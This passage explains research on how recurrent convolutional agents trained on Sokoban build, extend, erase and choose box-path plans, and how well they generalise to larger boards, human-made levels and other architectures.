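The encoder consists of two convolutional layers with 4×4 kernels, and each gate then applies a 3×3 kernel to the result. Since there is no nonlinear operation between these three convolutions, they are equivalent to a single one:

$$W_{\text{merged}} = W_{\text{gate}} * W_{E2} * W_{E1}$$

Two 4×4 kernels in a row cover 7×7 squares, and a further 3×3 kernel extends this to 9×9. The three can be merged into a single 9×9 kernel that works directly on the colours of the picture, where the agent is green, boxes are brown and targets are red. The merged kernel gives the same result as the three separate convolutions except near the edges of the board.

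In the first layer, the merged kernels for the box channels raise the values of squares ahead of a box or the agent, and of squares behind a target. For a channel that represents pushes to the right, these are the squares to the right of a box and to the left of a target. Paths can therefore start from both ends, as Bush and colleagues saw in their decoded arrows, though one of the first layer's box-right channels starts paths only at the box and the agent.

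The evidence for this step comes from inspecting the weights, which is more convincing here than usual because the merged kernels show exactly how each coloured square contributes. An activation trace from a level with two equally short routes from a box to a target is consistent with this, since pieces of both routes are visible on the second tick. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report removing these kernels to see whether paths still form.

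A merged kernel sums contributions from separate squares, so a target three squares away contributes the same amount whether or not a wall stands in between. Another mechanism therefore has to correct the path segments that start on the wrong side of a wall.

### Lengthening a path

Linear plan extension kernels lengthen a path by one square in a straight line. Leaving out the gates, one can sketch what happens in a box-right channel along a single row. If $a(x)$ is the channel's value on square $x$, the next value is roughly

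$$a'(x) = K\,a(x) + F\,a(x-1) + B\,a(x+1) + s(x)$$

The weight $K$ preserves a square's existing value. The forward weight $F$ raises the value if the square to the left is marked, since a box moving right from that square will arrive on this one. The backward weight $B$ raises it if the square to the right is marked, since a box could have reached that square from this one. The last term, $s(x)$, contains contributions from the board and other channels.

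Suppose a corridor has seven squares, with a box on square 1 and the target on square 7. The box has to move right from each of squares 1 to 6, so the network must mark those six squares "right". Suppose also that the encoder has marked squares 1 and 6, and that each pass of the kernels lengthens a path by exactly one square at each open end.

```
Square         1  2  3  4  5  6  7
Board          $                 .
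Start          >              >
After pass 1   >  >        >  >
After pass 2   >  >  >  >  >  >
```

Two passes complete the path. If only square 1 had a mark at the start and the kernels could only extend the path forward, reaching square 6 would take five passes.

Every recurrent layer applies its own kernels, so a path could in principle grow by three squares per tick. Taufeeque and colleagues report that on a 20×20 level, paths extended 7 to 10 squares from the box and from the target "within the first four steps", but the picture they cite comes from the fourth tick, early in the second step. The paths grew by about two squares per tick, including the head start from the encoder, if "steps" meant ticks, and by less than one square per tick if it meant steps. The rate inferred from Bush and colleagues' corridor experiment for the Cambridge agent was a little over one square per tick.

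The network extends plans around corners with turn plan extension kernels, which pass activation from one direction's channel to another's. For example, if a path brings a box down onto a square, a turn kernel adds some activation to the "right" channel at that square. The same kernel handles turns in paths that grow forward or backward. The turn kernels have smaller weights than the straight ones, so a path tends to continue straight while it can. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of conference slides by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, gives the order as straight extension first, then turns near walls or near squares where another path runs at right angles.

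The agent's channels have their own extension kernels, which stop at boxes and at the agent. They also receive a copy of the box paths. To push a box down, the agent must stand one square above it and step down. The kernel from one box-down channel to an agent-down channel shifts the path up by one square. The box channels connect boxes to targets, while the agent's channels copy those routes and add the walk from the agent to a box. This fits the earlier finding that on hard levels the agent's walking directions mostly follow from the box plan.

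The main weakness of this account is that the clear patterns appear in averages over many kernels. Taufeeque and colleagues also printed individual kernels that connect box-down channels to other box-down channels, and they acknowledge that most of these don't show the idealized pattern, although many do. The average is informative if the channels work together and their contributions add up, but it could also hide kernels that have a different function.

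In activation traces, paths grow as the averaged kernels would predict. There is less causal evidence that the extension kernels produce this growth. Taufeeque and colleagues don't report deleting those kernels on their own, and when they strengthened kernels to help the network on larger boards, they scaled up all the weights that read the layers' outputs, not only the extension kernels.

### Stopping at obstacles

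In the corridor example, a third pass would mark square 7, where the box should stop, and the square to the left of the box, where no box will be. The network prevents this by adding negative contributions at such squares, so that $s(x)$ outweighs the support from the neighbouring square.

Taufeeque and colleagues show this for a box-right channel in the middle layer, on a level where the path is already complete. They separated the inputs to the output gate by source. The input from the extension kernels alone extends onto the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that represent target locations subtract enough there to cancel it. Paths stop at walls in a similar way.

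The same kind of contribution shortens the path as the agent follows it. After a push, the new picture shows the box and the agent one square further along. Encoder kernels that detect them add values of the opposite sign to the planned moves, which deletes the move the agent has just made.

This evidence comes from weights and activation traces, not from a direct test. The blocked-path experiment is a partial test for walls, because when Taufeeque and colleagues reversed the negative values there, the path went straight through the wall.

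### Erasing a blocked path

A negative value can also undo a path that has already formed. In the equation for one row, $B$ passes along the value of the square to the right, whether positive or negative. If that value becomes strongly negative, the same weight that would have lengthened the path weakens it instead.

Suppose square 4 of the corridor is a wall, and pieces of path have already grown towards it from both ends. For simplicity, assume that a negative square turns a marked neighbour negative in one pass.

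```
Square         1  2  3  4  5  6  7
Board          $        #        .
Before         >  >  >  -  >  >
After pass 1   >  >  -  -  -  >
After pass 2   >  -  -  -  -  -
After pass 3   -  -  -  -  -  -
```

The backward kernel erases the path that grew forward from the box, and the forward kernel erases the path that grew backward from the target. In the real network, however, the encoder continues to support the squares near the box and the target, and the values settle where the positive and negative contributions balance. The network may therefore erase only the last few squares of a path, which leaves room for another route to branch off.

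Taufeeque and colleagues traced one such case on a 20×20 level:

1. A path grows backward from the target until it reaches a junction, D1. It can continue upwards there or turn left.
2. It continues upwards, because the straight kernels are stronger than the turn kernels. At D2 it meets a wall, turns, and runs along a box-right channel until it meets another wall at D3.
3. The output gate $o$ is strongly negative on the wall at D3. This reverses the sign of a positive cell state, so the channel becomes negative there.
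4. Forward extension kernels carry the negative value from D3 back towards D2, which weakens the upward path at D1.
5. The turn to the left, which the upward path had suppressed, now becomes active. The path grows along this route and joins the one coming from the box.

According to Taufeeque and colleagues' slides, the path is up against the wall at the second tick of the sixth step, and the corrected path is in place at the second tick of the tenth step, so the correction takes at most 12 ticks. The third stage depends on an output gate that can be negative. The output gate in the 2019 design can't be, so a network of that kind would have to make the cell state negative to get the same effect.

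To test this explanation, Taufeeque and colleagues flipped the sign of the values on the wall squares near D3 from negative to positive. The network then failed to backtrack, and its path led through the wall.

They repeated the test on transitions from 512 levels, using cases where the activation of a planned square fell by more than half in a single step after a neighbouring square's activation had become negative. They made the negative activation positive and counted a success if the planned square no longer lost activation. This worked in 85.1% of cases (±5.0) for long-term channels, which hold moves more than about ten steps ahead, and in 48.9% (±3.3) for short-term channels, which hold nearer moves.

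The result for long-term channels is good evidence that negative neighbours matter, but the test exaggerates their role. Changing −1 to +1 removes the negative influence and also adds positive support, which the extension kernels pass on to the same square. In the equation for one row, this changes the contribution by twice as much as setting the value to zero would. Setting it to zero would have been a cleaner test of whether the negative value caused the loss. The test also measures activation in the network, not whether the agent then chose a worse route.

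The explanation fails about half the time for short-term channels. Taufeeque and colleagues say that negative values in these channels also help to suppress competing directions and avoid deadlocks, and they expect the explanation to hold more often if such cases are excluded. That is plausible, but they did not rerun the test without them.

A simpler network from the same line of research seems to use negative values in a related way. *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at FAR.AI in early 2023, describes a recurrent convolutional network that learned from solved 9×9 mazes to draw the path through a maze. In its output on a 33×33 maze, negative values appeared to form at dead ends and spread from there, while positive values spread from the start and the goal. The spread seemed to pause at a junction until only one branch remained open.

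These mazes have no loops, so only one route connects any two places, and removing the dead ends leaves the solution. Sokoban levels often have several routes, so erasing the blocked ones is not enough. The evidence for the maze network is also weaker, since it comes from pictures of the output rather than from interventions.

### Competition between directions

A box can leave a square in only one direction at a time, but the extension kernels may support two. Kernels between the short-term channels resolve this conflict, which Taufeeque and colleagues call a winner-takes-all mechanism. Each direction's channel subtracts from the others on the same square, so a small difference in activation grows.

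A simplified example with invented weights shows how. Let $d$ be the value for "down" on the box's square and $r$ the value for "right", and let each pass replace them with

$$d' = 1.4\,d - 0.4\,r, \qquad r' = 1.4\,r - 0.4\,d$$

The sum of $d$ and $r$ stays the same, while their difference grows by 80% per pass. If $d$ starts at 0.52 and $r$ at 0.50, they are about 0.61 and 0.41 after four passes, and 0.85 and 0.17 after six. On the seventh pass, $r$ falls below zero. In the network, the gates also limit how large or small the values can get.

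Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrate the effect on the level with two equally short routes, one down then right, the other right then down. At first, both directions have similar values on the box's square, but by the sixth tick "down" has won. They trace the tie-break to the weights with which each channel reinforces itself, which are larger for "down" than for "right". When they set the kernels between the box-down and box-right channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

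This is a direct causal test, since removing the suspected weights removed the effect. But it covers one specially built level and one pair of directions, and Taufeeque and colleagues don't report how removing such kernels affects the share of ordinary levels the agent solves.

The long-term channels aren't part of this competition. If one box will cross a square to the right and another will later cross it downwards, the network can keep the second move in a long-term channel without the first move suppressing it.

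A further experiment suggests that a route's strength depends on both its length and how many squares it has left to complete. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the network's starting state so that it already held most of two routes to the same target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both had two squares left, the longer route won because the straight kernels brought it to the target with a higher value. The shorter route won when it had two squares left and the longer one had three.

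So the strength of a route doesn't seem to depend on its total length. The network usually finds short routes because they are completed sooner, and a completed route suppresses the others. The step penalty and discounting favoured short solutions during training, and the network could produce them this way without adding up the steps in each route. This test also used a single level, with a starting state that the network would not have produced on its own.

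### Part of a transition model

The extension kernels encode only part of a full transition model of Sokoban. A box pushed right moves to the next square on the right, and the forward kernel activates that square. The backward kernel encodes the same rule in reverse, and the negative contributions at walls encode that some moves are impossible.

*Interpreting learned search* describes the kernels as a transition model in the sense that they encode the game's dynamics. In the version that appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, Taufeeque and colleagues claim only that the kernels represent "part of a learned transition model", which fits the evidence better.

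The mechanisms that Taufeeque and colleagues describe determine which square a box would enter, but not whether the agent can get from its position to the square behind the box. The Cambridge agent dropped routes on which it couldn't get behind the box, so a network of this design can detect at least some of these routes, but the extension kernels don't explain how.

The network also has no single representation of a future position. Taufeeque and colleagues found that it treats each box separately. The negative contributions that stop a path come from the current board, so they wouldn't stop a path through a corridor that is free now but will be blocked once another box moves into it. The network still handles many such interactions, so it must use something beyond these kernels.

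Taufeeque and colleagues count the deletion of completed moves as further evidence of an internal transition model. This evidence is less persuasive because the deletion happens after the network has received the new picture. It shows that the network keeps its stored plan up to date, but not that it predicted the new position.

### What remains unexplained

The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves a second box, and then returns to the first, which can save walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch. They also found that moving the agent by one square, or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle, can make the network choose a different route, even when the change doesn't affect which route is best.

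The researchers also don't know why paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction. This tendency appears only when the box and the target are at most 10 to 15 squares apart. The merged encoder kernels span only about four squares each way, so they can't produce it by themselves.

Taufeeque and colleagues went through the 96 channels of the three layers by hand and labelled them by what they store, but 21 have no label. In an appendix, they describe these as not very useful, but in the main text they report that some of them matter at times and seem to be used on harder levels. They call the unlabelled channels heuristics and believe they affect the agent's moves only through the short-term path channels. If so, the unlabelled channels could strengthen or weaken a path for reasons not yet identified, such as a deadlock that the path would cause.

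Writing the mechanisms as a separate program and checking whether it builds the same paths as the network would be a demanding test of the whole account. Taufeeque and colleagues tried coding an explicit causal graph of the algorithm, but list this among the methods that didn't work well. So nobody knows how many levels the described mechanisms could solve on their own, or how often they would choose the same route as the network.

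## Levels unlike those seen in training

The extension kernels apply the same rule at every square, so they should be able to build paths on boards of any size. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by running the FAR.AI agent on larger boards, most of them puzzles designed by people. Bush and colleagues changed the Cambridge agent's levels in other ways, for example by removing the player. Both networks could still build sensible paths on unfamiliar boards, but the FAR.AI agent failed most of the human-designed levels, including many no larger than its training levels.

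### A new head for larger boards

The agent can't take a larger board because its head has separate weights for each of the 3,200 numbers that layer 3 produces on a 10×10 board. The encoder and the recurrent layers don't have this restriction.

Taufeeque and colleagues therefore replaced the head. They trained four linear probes, one per direction, to read a single square of layer 3 after the last tick and predict whether the agent would move in that direction next. When they later studied the channels, they found that even a square far from the agent contains this information because some channels mark the next move on the agent's own square, and max-pooling copies it to every square of another channel. When they edited the copied signal, the agent's move changed as intended 99.7% of the time.

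The probes give a separate answer at each square, so the new head has to combine them. For each move $a$, it computes a score

$$s_a = 1.21\,m_a - 0.06\,M_a + 0.21\,q_a + b_a$$

where $m_a$ is the mean of the probe's outputs over the board, $M_a$ is their maximum, $q_a$ is the proportion of squares with a positive output, and $b_a$ is a constant for that move. The move with the highest score wins. Taufeeque and colleagues fitted these weights on 3,000 Boxoban levels to match the original head's choices. The whole replacement has about 135 parameters, compared with 0.8 million in the original.

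The new head agreed with the old one on 83% of moves in the training set and 77.9% on medium validation levels. That much disagreement is a large handicap. At the lower rate, if the disagreements were independent, the two heads would make the same 30 moves in a row only about once in 1,800 attempts. The agent still solves many levels, so most disagreements are probably harmless, such as a step it can reverse. But some will be pushes it can't undo, so a failure on a large board may come from the new head even if the stored plan was good. Running both heads on the same 10×10 levels would show how much the replacement hurts performance.

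### Results on human-made levels

The test levels come from Borgar Þorsteinsson's online collection *Sokoban: levels* (2009), which contains 23 sets by various designers. Names such as "Yoshio Automatic" suggest that programs generated a few of the sets. Taufeeque and colleagues gave the agent up to 1,000 steps on large levels, compared with 120 on ordinary ones.

| Size of level | Solved | Share |
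|---|---|---|
| Neither side longer than 10 | 221 of 486 | 45% |
| One side longer than 10 | 38 of 203 | 19% |
| Both sides longer than 10 | 64 of 484 | 13% |

The success rate falls as the boards get larger, but even in the first row it is far below the agent's 76.6% on medium Boxoban levels. Either the new head causes much of this gap, or human-made levels are hard for the agent for reasons other than size.

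Results for the separate sets favour the second explanation, because the same head did very well on some sets and badly on others.

| Set | Levels | Solved without waiting | Best result | Thinking steps at best result | Largest level solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimitri & Yorick | 61 | 86.9% | 93.4% | 2 | 10×12 |
| Sokoban Jr. 1 | 60 | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 | 18×21 |
| Simple Sokoban | 61 | 55.7% | 62.3% | 16 | 16×19 |
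| Sokoban Jr. 2 | 54 | 48.1% | 53.7% | 2 | 14×27 |
| Microban | 155 | 31.0% | 31.6% | 64 | 14×10 |
| XSokoban | 40 | 2.5% | 5.0% | 128 | 13×19 |
| Nabokosmos | 40 | 0% | 0% | – | – |

The designer of Dimitri & Yorick made it for children. Taufeeque and colleagues report that the agent generally scores higher on levels that people find easier. They say they also struggled with the sets in which the agent solved no levels. Nabokosmos is one of these sets, although none of its levels has both sides longer than 10.

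Difficulty also explains most of the results on large boards. Without thinking steps, the agent solved 59 levels with both sides longer than 10, and 56 of them come from just three sets: Sokoban Jr. 1, Sokoban Jr. 2 and Simple Sokoban. Those sets contain 110 such levels, so the agent solved about half. In all the other sets together, it solved 3 out of 370. (The total of 64 in the first table apparently includes some levels that it solved only after waiting.)

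The largest levels the agent solved, at 18×21 and 14×27, each have 378 squares, nearly four times as many as a 10×10 training level. In the best few sets, the largest solved level has three to four times the area and number of boxes of a training level. Taufeeque and colleagues write that this is true of every set, but in several the largest solved level is barely bigger than 10×10.

### Levels that need a long wait

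Taufeeque and colleagues also let the agent wait for between 2 and 128 steps before its first move, doubling the number each time. In their table, three sets of levels did best with 16 steps and Microban with 64, although they report that most sets benefited from two to four steps and no more, with XSokoban as the only exception. The gains are small. On Simple Sokoban, waiting raised the number of solved levels from 34 to 38, and choosing the best of eight waiting times after seeing the results makes such gains look larger than they are.

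The exception in XSokoban is level 29, which the agent solved only after 128 thinking steps, or 384 ticks. It's unclear what the network was doing for so long, since even a path growing by one square per tick could cross the board many times in 384 ticks. The network may be trying and erasing one route after another, or its memory may keep changing and just happened to be in a good state after 128 steps. No longer wait was tested, so it's unknown whether the agent would still succeed after 256.

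Another level gives better evidence that a long wait can help, because the agent solved it with every wait of 32 thinking steps or more. Waiting can also do harm, as it did on some medium Boxoban levels. The agent solved one of the human-made levels with any wait from 0 to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more.

### Zig-zag corridors and stronger kernels

Human-made levels mix several kinds of difficulty, so Taufeeque and colleagues built zig-zag levels to test distance more directly. In these levels, the agent must push boxes from the left side of the board to targets on the right through a series of vertical lanes. A person would find them tedious but easy, because they require almost no decisions.

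The agent solved all of these levels up to 15×15, which has five lanes, but none from 16×16 upwards, however long it waited. On the larger boards, it pushed boxes through some of the lanes but couldn't find the rest of the route. Both the number of lanes and their length grow with the board, so this test doesn't show which of the two causes the failure.

A second test used the 20×20 level on which Taufeeque and colleagues had traced how the network erases a blocked path. The agent solved that level but failed 30×30 and 40×40 versions of it. On the 40×40 board, the values in the path channels faded as the path grew, and the path never extended beyond 10 to 15 squares.

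An example with an invented number shows how this can happen. If each new square of a path receives 0.85 times the value of the previous one, the value falls to 20% of its starting value after 10 squares and to 9% after 15. (The real network also has gates and contributions from the board.) On a 10×10 board with a target nearby, a path rarely has to cover that distance before it meets another piece growing from the other end, so training would not have penalized the decay much.

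Multiplying the weights by 1.2 raises the factor from 0.85 to 1.02, so the path no longer fades. Taufeeque and colleagues tried this on the real network without retraining it, multiplying by 1.2 the kernels that each layer applies to the output of the layer below and to its own previous output. The network then solved zig-zag levels up to 25×25 and the other level up to 40×40.

Their paper is inconsistent about the size of the change. The main text gives a factor of 1.4 for the 40×40 level, but the appendix gives 1.2 and reports that the network failed on a 40×40 board at 1.4. In that failure, the plan got stuck in a loop that the network couldn't erase, while values elsewhere on the board changed chaotically from step to step. The 1.2 figure is probably right, because the appendix describes the experiment in more detail.

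The network has to keep a path strong enough to cross the board but weak enough for negative values from a wall to erase it. Larger weights help the path cross the board but, beyond some point, apparently make it too hard to erase, as in the failure at 1.4. Even at 1.2, paths faded on much larger boards.

The repair suggests that the original network failed because the signal was too weak. The network already had the rules for extending a path and turning corners, since a single multiplication could not have added them. It is less clear which weights were too weak. Taufeeque and colleagues describe the repair as strengthening the plan extension kernels, but scaling only the path channels' kernels worked less well, so something outside those channels must also have needed strengthening. One candidate is pool-and-inject, because a single active square has a weight of 1/100 in the mean on a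 10×10 board but only 1/1,600 on a 40×40 board.

The evidence also comes from only two level patterns, both built by hand and requiring long routes. A broader test would run the strengthened network on the 420 large levels from Þorsteinsson's collection that the original network failed. If distance was the main obstacle, the strengthened network should solve many of them. It would also be useful to know how many ordinary levels the network no longer solves after the change.

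### Boards with no player, more boxes or moving walls

Bush and colleagues kept the board at 8×8 and changed what was on it. They decoded the Cambridge agent's box routes over the first few steps, again using a few hand-built levels of each kind.

One set of levels had boxes and targets but no player, so nothing could move. The network had not been trained on any levels like this, but it still formed routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has a search procedure that aims to connect boxes with targets and runs wherever both are present.

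The result also suggests that at least the first stage of planning doesn't depend on the player, which fits the account of the FAR.AI agent's kernels, where box paths start at boxes and targets and grow from there. If the network accepted a route only after checking that the player could get behind the box, it should have rejected every route on these boards. In some of these levels, the network formed a plan and lost it completely many steps later. Bush and colleagues can't explain this. Perhaps the network needs some signal from the player to sustain a plan, or perhaps the plan fades when no push ever happens.

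When levels had five or six boxes and as many targets, the network again connected the boxes to the targets. This may explain how DRC agents trained on four boxes in the 2019 experiments could solve levels with seven. A convolution that builds a route for one box will also build one for a fifth, provided that the routes don't interfere with each other.

Bush and colleagues also added a wall partway through an episode, blocking an obvious route between a box and a target. Walls never move in the training levels, so the network could have learned to choose a route and never check it against the board again. In the examples, it dropped the blocked route and formed another. Bush and colleagues also report successful planning in levels where a wall disappears and opens a better route. The network receives the current picture on every step, and in the FAR.AI agent, walls in the picture produce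 the negative values that erase a path. A similar mechanism would handle a new wall without detecting that the board had changed.

### Two boxes and one target

The FAR.AI agent can also fail on ordinary boards. The level in which it keeps pushing two boxes on and off the same target is a 10×10 level from the medium training set, and nothing in it would take the path channels beyond their normal range.

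Taufeeque and colleagues compare this behaviour to Sussman's anomaly, a problem that Gerald Sussman described in 1973 using a program that stacked blocks. Block C sits on block A, and block B is on the table beside them. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the program starts with "A on B", it moves C aside and puts A on B, but then has to take A off again to put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it buries A under both other blocks. The solution is to interleave the two goals by moving C to the table, putting B on C, and then putting A on B.

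The comparison fits the agent's behaviour, though the cause is slightly different. Sussman's two goals can both be met if they are tackled in the right order. In the Sokoban level, no order would work because a target can hold only one box, so the other has to go elsewhere. The network seems to choose a target for each box without considering the other box.

Continuing to push the box on and off the target lowers the agent's total reward, because the reward for pushing it on and the penalty for pushing it off cancel out, and every step carries a further penalty. The network could in principle record in its memory that it had already tried this, but it evidently doesn't use such a record to stop. Such failures are rare, however.

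### A general procedure or a set of local habits?

In a related line of work, researchers trained recurrent networks on easy problems and then ran them for longer on harder ones, hoping that the networks had learned a general method. Taufeeque and colleagues cite *On logical extrapolation for mazes with recurrent and implicit networks* (Knutson, Rabeendran and colleagues, 2024) as arguing that such networks fail to generalize and do not implement correct algorithms.

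By that standard, the FAR.AI agent fails too. A correct algorithm for following a corridor would also work on a 16×16 board if it had enough time, but the agent didn't solve that level however long it waited. But an algorithm can be incorrect in very different ways. A network that had memorized common corridor shapes would fail on long corridors, and larger weights would be unlikely to help it. Increasing the FAR.AI agent's existing weights by 20% raised the largest board it could solve from 15×15 to 25×25. This is good evidence that it builds paths by a general procedure whose range depends on the strength of the signal.

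The procedure is also local, since each kernel covers only a square and its neighbours. Many correct methods for finding a route, such as flooding a maze outwards from the exit, apply a local rule everywhere. On an unfamiliar board, the agent's repeated rule often still gives the right result for a single box with a clear route.

The evidence for general planning is much weaker on levels where boxes interfere with each other. The agent solved about half of the large levels in three easy sets and almost none in the others, and it also failed whole sets of small ones. Weak signals over long distances can't explain the failures on small boards. The new head probably accounts for some of them, but the agent solved 85% of Sokoban Jr. 1 with the same head. More likely, the agent relies on habits for ordering boxes and assigning them to targets that work on randomly generated levels with four boxes,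 and puzzle designers deliberately build levels where such habits fail.

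## Other networks and another game

The account of path channels and extension kernels is based on one trained network, and another training run might have produced a different solution. Taufeeque and colleagues therefore repeated part of their analysis on four more DRC(3,3) networks with different random seeds. Both research groups also probed DRC networks with other numbers of layers and ticks, as well as networks with no memory, and Bush and colleagues trained a DRC to play a version of Pac-Man. The researchers could decode planned routes from all of the Sokoban networks, but there is less evidence for networks and games that differ more from DRC(3,3) and Sokoban.

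### Four more training runs

Labelling 96 channels by hand in every network would be slow, so Taufeeque and colleagues wrote an automatic method. For each channel, it calculates how well the values predict which squares a box or the agent will leave in a given direction. It measures this by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the channel has a higher value on a random square where the move will happen than on a random square where it won't. Guessing scores 0.5. The method also tries shifted and sign-reversed versions of each channel, and accepts a label if the AUC is above 0.95. A path channel counts as long-term if it predicts moves 50 steps ahead better than the next move, and as short-term if the opposite holds.

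On the original network, the method found the box and agent channels with an F1 score of 73.7%. The table shows how many it found in all five networks.

| Network | Box channels | Agent channels | Short-term | Long-term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31 | 7 | 33 | 5 |
| Second seed | 21 | 7 | 26 | 2 |
| Third seed | 28 | 8 | 31 | 5 |
| Fourth seed | 27 | 8 | 30 | 5 |
| Fifth seed | 27 | 6 | 28 | 5 |

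Every network has at least three times as many box channels as agent channels, and a few channels that hold moves far in advance. These counts are approximate. In the original network, Taufeeque and colleagues had found by hand only 20 channels that track boxes alone, and another 29 that combine several directions.

The threshold of 0.95 is also less strict than it looks for pushes that are about to happen. Suppose a channel only marks where the four boxes are on a 100-square board. The square with the box that moves next scores the same as the other three box squares and higher than the remaining 96, which gives an AUC of about 0.98. Some of the short-term channels may therefore mark boxes rather than routes. The long-term channels don't have this problem, because most of the squares that a box will leave 50 steps from now have no box on them yet.

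The averaged extension kernels have the same forward and backward pattern in all five networks. The evidence that directions compete is less uniform. Taufeeque and colleagues report that "most" of the networks have the expected pattern, in which each direction reinforces itself and has negative or weaker connections to the others. But a weaker connection that is still positive wouldn't let one direction suppress another. The team reports no edits to the four new networks, so the causal evidence for these mechanisms still comes from the original one.

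### One layer and one tick

Taufeeque and colleagues trained a box-direction probe on DRC(1,1) and got an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels, compared with 86.4% for DRC(3,3) on hard levels. The probe predicted the next few pushes well, but it was worse than the DRC(3,3) probe at predicting pushes far ahead. They conclude that the smaller network makes only short-term plans. Part of the difference may come from the probe, which has only 64 numbers to use at each square because DRC(1,1) has one layer instead of three.

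The plan in DRC(1,1) also became longer and more accurate during thinking steps, though its F1 reached only about 60%, compared with 84% for DRC(3,3). After waiting, the agent placed its first three boxes later and its fourth box earlier, so it too became less greedy. Unlike with DRC(3,3), the levels it solved only after a longer wait didn't have longer solutions on average. Extra time seems to help the smaller network avoid some early mistakes but not solve levels that need longer solutions.

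Thinking steps removed about 60% of early cycles in DRC(1,1), compared with about 75% in DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues take this to mean that more of the smaller network's cycles are accidental. Another possible reason is that a thinking step gives DRC(1,1) one tick instead of three, so the same number of steps may leave more of its plans unfinished. It's also unclear how typical this network is, because the group's DRC(1,1) training runs were unstable and didn't reproduce the learning curve from 2019, whereas their DRC(3,3) runs did.

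### Nine layers or nine ticks

Bush and colleagues also probed and edited the DRC(9,1) and DRC(1,9) networks they had tested with thinking steps. DRC(9,1) is more informative about other kinds of agent because it runs once per step, as most recurrent networks do.

In DRC(3,3), the probes could read both box and agent directions in every layer. In DRC(9,1), they could read box directions reliably only in layers 6 to 8, and agent directions only in layers 8 and 9. This order fits the view that the network plans the boxes' routes first and works out the agent's path from them. In Bush and colleagues' example levels, DRC(9,1) also took more moves to form a plan than the other two networks, probably because each layer updates its memory only once per move. A route stored in layer 7, for example, can change only once before the agent acts.

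Bush and colleagues could edit the plan in DRC(9,1), but only after making the added vectors four times as large. Edits to box routes were much more successful in layer 6 than in layer 8, even though the probe was somewhat more accurate in layer 8. The researchers suggest that layers 6 to 8 all store the box plan but only layer 6 changes it.

In DRC(1,9), the directions could also be read at the squares concerned, and edits changed the agent's walking route very often and its box routes somewhat less often. Its plan became more accurate over the 45 ticks of five thinking steps, although these steps hardly helped it solve more levels. It may often have settled on a bad route and then followed it exactly.

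A network with only one tick per move can therefore store a plan that researchers can read and edit, and so can a network with only one layer. DRC(1,1), which has one layer and one tick per move, also stores box directions that probes can read, but the results for it don't include any edits.

### A network with no memory

All of these networks carry information from one move to the next. A ResNet computes each move from the current picture alone, so if it also stores a plan, a network doesn't need recurrence to store one.

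Taufeeque and colleagues trained a ResNet with nine blocks and 3.07 million parameters, more than twice as many parameters as DRC(3,3). It solved 97.9% of unfiltered test levels but only 59.4% of medium ones, compared with 99.3% and 76.6% for DRC(3,3). A box-direction probe reached an F1 score of 84.5% and predicted about 80% of pushes 50 steps ahead.

That F1 score is close to the 86.4% for DRC(3,3), but the probe's task was easier. It took 1,024 numbers per square as input, from every block at once, instead of 192, and Taufeeque and colleagues tested it on medium levels instead of hard ones. When they trained probes on one layer at a time, the best score was only 63.9%. They infer that the layers compute different parts of the plan. If so, the complete plan may not exist at any one point in the network, and the large probe may be combining the parts.

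The single-layer scores rose through the early and middle layers, so the ResNet seems to improve its plan during a single pass. The plan didn't improve as the episode went on, which is what we would expect from a network that starts again on every move. Thinking steps can't help it either, because the same picture always produces the same output.

For the same reason, Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the ResNet can't pace. They infer this from its design and don't report counting its cycles. A network without memory can still walk in a circle, but it gains nothing from this. When it returns to the same position, it computes the same move probabilities, and if it always takes the highest-rated move, it will never leave the circle.

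Bush and colleagues trained a different ResNet, with 24 blocks, for 250 million steps. The accuracy of their probes peaked at about the tenth block for box directions and about the sixteenth for agent directions. They also decoded the box plan on the first move of four levels. In two of them, the network had a working plan by the tenth block. In one of these two, the first block's plan sent both left-hand boxes to the same target, and later blocks redirected the lower one. The DRC made a similar correction over several ticks.

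Bush and colleagues edited this network too, again with vectors four times the usual size. The edits were very successful in the first block for both agent and box routes, although the probes were more accurate in later blocks. They suggest that the first block forms an initial plan that is easy to change, and that later blocks refine it.

Another explanation is that the edits changed how the network represented the board. The first block is close to the input image, and detecting a wall on a square is one of the easiest ways to predict that no box will ever leave it. Adding the "never" vector along the short route may therefore have had much the same effect as drawing walls there, which would also make the agent take the long route. Bush and colleagues call the ResNet evidence preliminary in their conference slides, and this alternative explanation is a good reason to be cautious about it.

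### What recurrence adds

A ResNet can represent future pushes and revise them from block to block, so a network can represent a plan without recurrence. But it needs recurrence to keep improving the same plan from one move to the next. Memory alone isn't enough, since the flat LSTM in the 2019 experiments didn't benefit from waiting.

The FAR.AI ResNet performs 27 convolutions in sequence before every move, however difficult the level. DRC(3,3) performs only nine layers of recurrent computation before its first move, but it carries its memory from move to move, so by its fourth move it has performed 36, and the total continues to grow. This may be why DRC(3,3) is much better on medium levels with fewer than half the parameters. But the two networks also differ in their kernels, gates and pooling, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of memory. Erasing a trained DRC's memory before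 every move wouldn't isolate that effect either, because the network has learned to rely on its memory. A fairer test would be to train a DRC that loses its memory after each move but has enough ticks to match the ResNet's depth.

### Mini PacMan

Bush and colleagues used Mini PacMan to test whether a DRC would also plan in another game. Like Sokoban, it is played on a grid, but the agent has moving opponents.

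Each episode takes place in a new random 13×13 maze, where the agent eats the food on every open square while ghosts chase it using A* search. If the agent steps on one of four power pills, the ghosts flee and the agent can eat them for the next 20 turns. It earns 1 point for food, 2 for a pill and 5 for a ghost. Once it has eaten all the food, a new level begins in the same maze with new food and new ghosts, usually more of them. The episode ends when a ghost catches the agent or when the agent spends 500 steps on one level. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on this game for 250 million steps, in the same way as their Sokoban agents.

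They first tried the agent label from Sokoban, which gives the direction from which the agent will next step onto a square, and found little evidence that the network represents it. This is not surprising, because in Mini PacMan the agent has to visit every square with food and then start again, whereas in Sokoban it never returns to most squares. The label for a distant square may therefore depend on a move the agent makes hundreds of steps later, and that move depends on where the ghosts will be.

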